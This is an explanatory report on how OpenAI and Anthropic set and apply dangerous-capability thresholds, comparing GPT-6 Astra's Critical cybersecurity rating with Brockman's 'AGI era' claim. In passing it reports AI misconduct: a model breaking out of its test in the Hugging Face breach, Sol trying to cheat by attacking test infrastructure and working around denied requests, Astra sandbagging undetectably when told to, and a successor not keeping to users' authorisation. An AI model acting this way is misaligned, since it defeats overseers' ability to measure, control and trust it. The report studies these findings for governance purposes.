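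### When testers cannot rule it out

Even if a threshold were perfectly worded, tests would leave doubt about whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because someone may later build a better harness or find a better way to prompt it. Nvidia's additions to Claude Opus 5, for example, improved its performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games without any retraining.

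A high score is also inconclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help to rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish it. A model that cannot explain how to grow a bacterium is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but one that explains it well may still be unable to help. Ruling a capability out also takes judgement, because a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The model needs to fail by a wide margin, and testers have to decide how wide.

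In biology, Anthropic's models are in what the company calls the "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available before the work was finished.

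Both companies respond by taking precautions when they cannot show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had a firm answer, then concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. It had taken a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold.

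The precaution is sensible, because unnecessary safeguards do much less damage than the harm these thresholds describe. But it makes the labels harder to interpret. "We treated the model as Critical" may mean that testers demonstrated the capability or that they could not rule it out. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards on its own models, but gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

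A developer also has to decide how much doubt is enough to declare a threshold crossed, and two companies with the same doubts might decide differently. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised earlier.

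None of this helps if a developer misjudges which models need monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out of its test. According to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Commitments that changed

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards, but not a model's rating, if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly when version 2 came out, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk"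 model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The argument for OpenAI's clause is reasonable. Once attackers can get a capability elsewhere, withholding it protects fewer people and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the conditions are met. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum, and the others would only have to stay a little above it.

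Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk". Part of the apparent retreat from that policy comes from a change in what the labels measure. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. In version 2, it calls this approach flawed and instead rates the model's underlying capability and assesses the safeguards separately. OpenAI therefore might not have called a model high-risk in 2023 even if it would now rate that model High in capability.

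The change still made the limit harder to check, because it replaced a rating with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states how much assurance it needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". It adds that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap became a practical problem with Astra. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and let other work continue. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that a rewrite was already under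 way and that most of the existing document dates back to 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical, apparently under the old version.

It is hard to say whether this broke the rule to halt development. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify, so work that met them could continue. The framework never described a Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare the controls with.

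OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November, but it has issued parts of a new approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of an activity. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

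Anthropic changed its policy further and explained the change more openly. It gave three reasons: the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could meet alone. As an example of such a requirement, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept binding rules by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

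An honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one that the company has quietly made meaningless. But Anthropic's own account offers some evidence for binding rules. Anthropic says its original policy forced it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that the resulting safeguards proved affordable. It is not yet clear whether goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself will create the same pressure.

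### Keeping judgement, and letting others check it

Both companies say they rely on judgement because the tests are not good enough to replace it. Leaked test questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a poor test harness can make it look safer. Anthropic says that the science of evaluation cannot yet provide "dispositive answers". These are good reasons not to decide by score alone, but they don't explain why everyone making the judgement should work for, or answer to, the company that wants to release the model.

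Outside critics of the frameworks have mostly had to work from the published text. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework provides for expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest, who would see the company's Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their conclusions. In February 2026 the company said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

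OpenAI went further on access in November, under political pressure after the Hugging Face breach. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the organisations can see unfinished models, source code and training data, and can question the staff responsible. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

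Their reports could show whether the safeguards work, but the Safety Advisory Group also has to judge whether a model has reached High or Critical. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers that decision.

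## What did OpenAI claim for GPT-6 Astra, and on what evidence?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, after more than three weeks of extra testing. On September 3, at the end of a press briefing, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On August 6, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in the then-unreleased Astra. It announced this the next day. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship that Astra would replace, only High, and had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that February.

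OpenAI restricted the networks and tools Astra could reach, strengthened the encryption of the model's files and began monitoring every agent that ran on it. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

The Critical assessment caused only part of the delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which it later attributed to the Hugging Face hack in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. Because of the assessment, OpenAI tightened security for all work on Astra and added monitoring whenever the model used tools, even outside training and testing. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. The company's largest planned training run,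 for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Most users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber work. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same abilities could make attackers more effective as well as help defenders repair serious weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The restriction also hinders defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these proof tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted security staff.

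OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days.

### What Brockman claimed

Brockman told the briefing that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

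When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (a reference to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had already described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack and calls the company "flippant". Siegler predicts that every headline will quote the welcome and that the qualifications will do little to soften it.

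Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself did not officially call Astra AGI. OpenAI's launch post calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Some coverage still attributed the AGI claim to the company. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and included the definition from OpenAI's charter. That definition is still the obvious standard for judging Brockman's claim, since it is his own company's and he offered no other.

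### The scores

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests relevant to the two claims. Most of the figures come from OpenAI's system card or from its launch results, which Franzen, TNW (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison reported. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, and Irregular, a security company, ran their own tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
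|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Work out unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | Operate a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Administer systems and engineer software | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser engine | 78.5% | 100% |
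| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in a wider range of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two results

The most widely repeated score after the launch was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It is missing from the table because Astra got it with a different harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

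A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many moves, and the harness determines what information the model retains from one move to the next. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it, so the model can build on its earlier work.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 for the full test, compared with $26,000 for the other.

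OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that retained reasoning and condensed history had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. Both positions are reasonable. A person playing these games would remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so the Provider Adapter probably gives a better picture of what Astra can do in use. The Standard harness is better for comparing models.

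Many outlets, including TNW at first, mixed results from different harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, still the largest gain in the table. The 99.9% is weaker evidence about Astra in particular, because Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. A vendor's test of its own product is limited evidence, but the claim is consistent with Nvidia's earlier result on the public games.

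Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss, because it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The games were new to Astra, so this is some evidence against the standing objection that language models aren't intelligent because they reproduce patterns from their training data. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change", but he also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

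### Does Astra outperform people at most valuable work?

Astra's score of 97.6% on FrontierMath does little to show whether it meets the charter's standard, which covers most economically valuable work. The score is evidence of extraordinary skill in mathematics, and the model also helped improve a published result on the gaps between prime numbers, but very few people earn their living by solving research mathematics problems.

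OSWorld 2.0 comes closer, because Brockman's argument depended on computer use. Companies have had to connect AI systems separately to each program they want them to operate. Brockman pointed out that the screen, keyboard and mouse people use are already an interface designed for a general-purpose intelligence. An agent that can use them can in principle do almost anything an office worker does at a desk. He told reporters that Astra felt like the first agent able to do so in an extremely useful way.

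Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld subset. It improved on Sol mainly in speed, taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete a multi-step business process across different applications. An agent with that record would need close checking, which fits poorly with the charter's phrase "highly autonomous". Without scores for people on the same tasks, neither result can show whether Astra outperforms them.

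OpenAI has a test designed for that comparison, GDPval, which measures performance on real workplace tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that GDPval was absent from the launch materials. The capability assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no GDPval result either, but that means little because the assessment covers only the three dangers that OpenAI tracks. The omission from the launch materials is more awkward, because OpenAI published a long list of other scores on the day its president spoke of AGI, and GDPval is the test closest to its own definition of AGI. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for leaving it out.

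Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, ran its own version of GDPval, covering 44 occupations. Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position, according to Live Science. On the company's general Intelligence Index, the two models at first tied at 61, behind models from Anthropic and Meta. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) listed Astra as joint first on September 7. Because the general ranking can change that much between versions, it is weak evidence for or against AGI. Astra's lower ranking on workplace tasks is more relevant to the charter's definition and counts against Brockman's claim.

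OpenAI's published numbers may also not be reliable. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, noticed that after the launch OpenAI cut Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back. Journalists had received a draft that gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. Reuel and Hardy attribute the revisions to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small adjustments to get the highest score. These revisions would not alter the argument about AGI, but they are a reason to treat the scores as Astra's performance under favourable conditions.

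### The best case for Brockman, and the objections

The case for the claim has to rest on breadth. A single model operates ordinary software, solves research mathematics, lays out circuit boards, drafts contracts, finds unknown security flaws and learns new games in fewer moves than most people. Someone could plausibly argue that these abilities amount to "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said tests during training suggested that Astra improved on Sol by more than Sol had improved on earlier models. Brockman's wording was also modest, since he spoke of an era and of how people might later see this moment.

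Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and doubted that a single test for AGI could ever exist.

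Walsh uses a stricter definition of AGI than OpenAI does. A system could fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy and still outperform adults at most paid work, so such a failure would rule out AGI under his definition but not under OpenAI's. His remark about ARC-AGI-3 is more damaging because it applies under either definition. Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI.

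Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show why it matters to specify the tools and memory. Johnson concluded that the public evidence cannot establish Astra as AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. By the same reasoning, the evidence cannot establish that Astra falls short of AGI either.

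### What OpenAI's testers found in cybersecurity

The Critical rating can be checked against a written standard. A model meets it by either exploiting zero-days of every severity in "many hardened" systems "without human intervention" or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI's description of its findings follows the zero-day condition, but in weaker terms. OpenAI says Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which leaves out severity and allows for a person guiding some steps.

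The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest part of the evidence. OpenAI warned that Astra's exposure to the flaws during training may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers gave it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. Recalling published flaws is useful to an attacker, but Astra didn't discover a new one.

On OpenAI's internal set of 20 serious browser-engine flaws, Astra took control far more often than Sol did and produced much less text. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its skill, because the flaws became public after Astra's training data ended. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. These are directly relevant to the word "unknown", although all of the flaws were in one kind of software.

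The expert-led tests address the terms "hardened" and "without human intervention". OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal and had it work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

- **Browser.** After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.
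- **Operating system.** Within 12 hours, Astra had used a previously unknown flaw to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

These results are the best support for the rating. Asking Astra to try again could count as human intervention, but this is a minor objection because the experts gave it a harder target and no hint about how to reach it. The bigger doubt is whether the results satisfy the word "many", because OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox and Linux leave the same doubt.

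Irregular found that Astra could exploit zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI included this finding in its system card, a few paragraphs after describing how Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. Both results can be true. Irregular may set a higher bar for "fully hardened" than OpenAI does for "hardened". OpenAI's specialists also used the highest reasoning setting, up to 64 helper agents and web access, whereas Irregular tested without the public internet. If the set-up explains the difference, OpenAI's results are more relevant, because the framework is about what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. If the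 difference comes from the targets, the rating looks more like a precaution than something OpenAI's tests demonstrated.

Less published evidence supports the condition about new kinds of attack. On Irregular's test of long offensive operations, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of all attempts. The system card does not show that the strategies were new or that the targets were hardened. Either condition is enough for the rating, so this gap does not undermine it.

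A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one, because a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose but cannot fake a working exploit. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and to conceal that it was doing so, the model succeeded, and OpenAI wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This casts no doubt on the cybersecurity rating, but it weakens the ratings that rest on what Astra failed to do, which were High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI that improves AI.

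### The two claims compared

| | "The AGI era" | Critical for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Brockman, giving a personal view | OpenAI, through the procedure in its framework |
| **Standard** | None stated | Two written conditions, of which one is enough |
| **Tests** | None named as decisive; general benchmarks released alongside | Benchmarks, expert-led attacks on real software, outside testing by Irregular |
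| **What OpenAI published** | Scores and product demonstrations | Results and their weaknesses in a system card; names of products and details of the attacks withheld |
| **Outside testers' findings** | ARC Prize found meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI | Irregular found many serious zero-days but no success against fully hardened targets |
| **What changed as a result** | No safeguard, and no contract | Stricter security and monitoring, delayed work, restricted access |

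OpenAI had a commercial interest in both claims. A model too dangerous for general release sounds impressive, and security firms may well pay for access to it. But the Critical rating took up company time and computing power and made the product less useful to some customers, whereas Brockman's remark did not commit the company to anything. The rating is also easier to challenge, because OpenAI would have to answer a sceptic on the evidence.

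### Did OpenAI update its framework first?

OpenAI appears not to have made the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical. The conditions it quoted on August 7, on September 1 and in the system card are all identical to those in the 2025 version. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so it did not strictly break a promise, but it released Astra without a published standard for Critical safeguards.

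### The successor that OpenAI shelved

Much of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra concerned the model's behaviour. Since the Hugging Face hack, the company had treated unauthorised action by a model as a danger separate from misuse by an attacker. It built a test around the kind of task that had led to the hack, giving the model an extremely hard problem and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Astra never tried to cheat in this test, whereas Sol did in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting.

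In simulated office work, Astra looked for a way around a warning or a denied request in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in a test "does not establish reliability across settings".

By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

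The reported problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, not a new level of capability. The High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do, so a successor could have the same ratings as GPT-6 Astra and still be less safe to release. Behaviour matters when OpenAI judges its safeguards, because the safeguards for a model with Critical cyber skills depend partly on the model following its instructions.

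## Does an AGI claim tell you that a model is dangerous?

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in the same week that the company's president welcomed the AGI era. But the record since 2025 suggests that the two kinds of statement seldom come together, so people outside the company probably can't treat talk of AGI as even a rough warning of danger.

### Threshold decisions and AGI claims since 2025

The table lists the main threshold decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with prominent claims that AGI had arrived or was close. "Precaution" means the developer added safeguards without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

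| Date | Model | Threshold decision | AGI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger protections against biological misuse (precaution) | None known |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology (precaution) | None known |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology (precaution) | None known; Altman called the term "not a super useful" one |
| Early 2026 | No single model | None | Altman: OpenAI has "basically" built AGI (withdrawn within days) |
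| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity (precaution) | None known for this model |
| March 2026 | No single model | None | Huang: AGI has been achieved |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld from general release as too powerful | None known |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity | Altman: nearly AGI |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness | None tied to the claim | Huang: AGI achieved for many tasks |
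| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Brockman: "the AGI era"; Huang: Astra is AGI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons) but not CB-2 (new ones) | None known |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | None known |

Nine of these models had a threshold decision, and of those, only Astra also prompted a claim that AGI had arrived. Altman's remark about GPT-5.6 came close to such a claim.

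There are only nine cases, and the developers chose them. They decided which dangers to track, wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and chose when to announce results. They can also change the thresholds. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic made CB-2 harder to reach when it rewrote the threshold in May 2026. CB-2 used to cover a model that could significantly help people trying to make a new weapon, but it now covers only a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. A model that falls short of CB-2 today might have met the earlier version.

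The cases also overlap, because a rating tends to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology "like other recent models", so the company's biology rating did not change from August 2025 to February 2026. Altman changed his answer about AGI several times during roughly the same months, so he can't have been basing it on that rating.

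### What the precautionary ratings meant

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which it designed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that check conversations for help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

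OpenAI was equally tentative two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the model, which can browse the web and operate a computer, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in comments reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI repeated the reservation almost word for word for GPT-5.

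Altman was less careful about cybersecurity. He posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but in the system card OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Executives can evidently overstate a danger rating as well as progress toward AGI.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment of the same model, found that it did well on well-defined tasks, such as explaining a vulnerability or spotting a badly configured system, but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular described High as a "conservative deployment posture". OpenAI then applied High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

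Astra's rating is firmer, since OpenAI concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold. But the company first warned about the model on August 7, almost four weeks before Brockman's remark about an AGI era, so anyone who waited for that remark would have reacted late. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the August finding was preliminary and that the company would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

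### Do general and dangerous capabilities rise together?

An executive who sincerely calls a model AGI is at least saying that it is very capable in general. That would be some warning of danger if general and dangerous capabilities rise together, as they have over time.

In the best-known measurement, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues set out to find which safety tests measure something other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its general capability score.

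Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on that score with their order on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. A correlation of 100% would mean identical orders, and 0% would mean no relationship. The correlations were 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity, so hazardous knowledge was close to being another measure of general ability. (They print the correlations with minus signs because they count ignorance of weapons as a good score.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams.

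These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that a model claimed to be AGI is dangerous. The models tested ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over a hundred times that many. Across such a wide range, almost all skills improve together. AGI claims concern the few models at the top, where differences in general ability are smaller and the developer's choices about training matter more. The test also covers only knowledge. Researchers use it to check whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and removing that knowledge would weaken the correlation.

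More recent tests measure what models can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes trials that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

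By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded on that network in six of ten attempts, up from three. In three of ten attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, describes a process that places less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. According to the summary, Anthropic considered catastrophic risk low, although the model had reached the top of many tests. A model can therefore be too powerful for general release and still, in its developer's view, pose little risk of catastrophe under the restrictions the developer has chosen.

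### Equally capable models, different dangers

General and dangerous capabilities have risen together over the years, but two models of the same generation are not necessarily equally dangerous. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest model on general release. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic presents it as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks. But it is weaker than Fable 5 in offensive hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided training it in those areas.

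Opus 5 also produced the game scores that Huang relied on in August. If thezvi is right, Huang's best evidence for AGI came from a model whose developer had held back its most dangerous skills.

A model can also be more dangerous than its general intelligence ranking suggests. Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol when Artificial Analysis first ranked it for general intelligence, but OpenAI put it a full level higher than Sol for cybersecurity.

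A single model can also be dangerous in one field and not in another. ChatGPT agent was High in biology, but its hacking skills were below the High threshold and about the same as those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.3-Codex was High in both fields but not in AI self-improvement. Its predecessor had significantly stronger cybersecurity skills than earlier models but fell short of High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. The label "AGI" covers a model's whole range of abilities, so a hospital's security team can't use it to judge whether to worry more than a virology laboratory should.

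An AGI claim also doesn't show what the public can get the model to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. The underlying intelligence is the same in both, but an ordinary user with bad intentions should get much less help from Fable.

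### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Exam scores may exaggerate how much a model helps someone do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests this in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease.

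Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, so the trial covered models to which developers had applied their stronger biological safeguards. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

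The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

The models may have helped so little because, according to the participants' records, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA, although they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. A novice would have trouble noticing such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more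 convinced that it would have helped.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

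Given the upper end of that range, mid-2025 models are unlikely to triple novices' success. The range is weak evidence about current models, or about users with more practice. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

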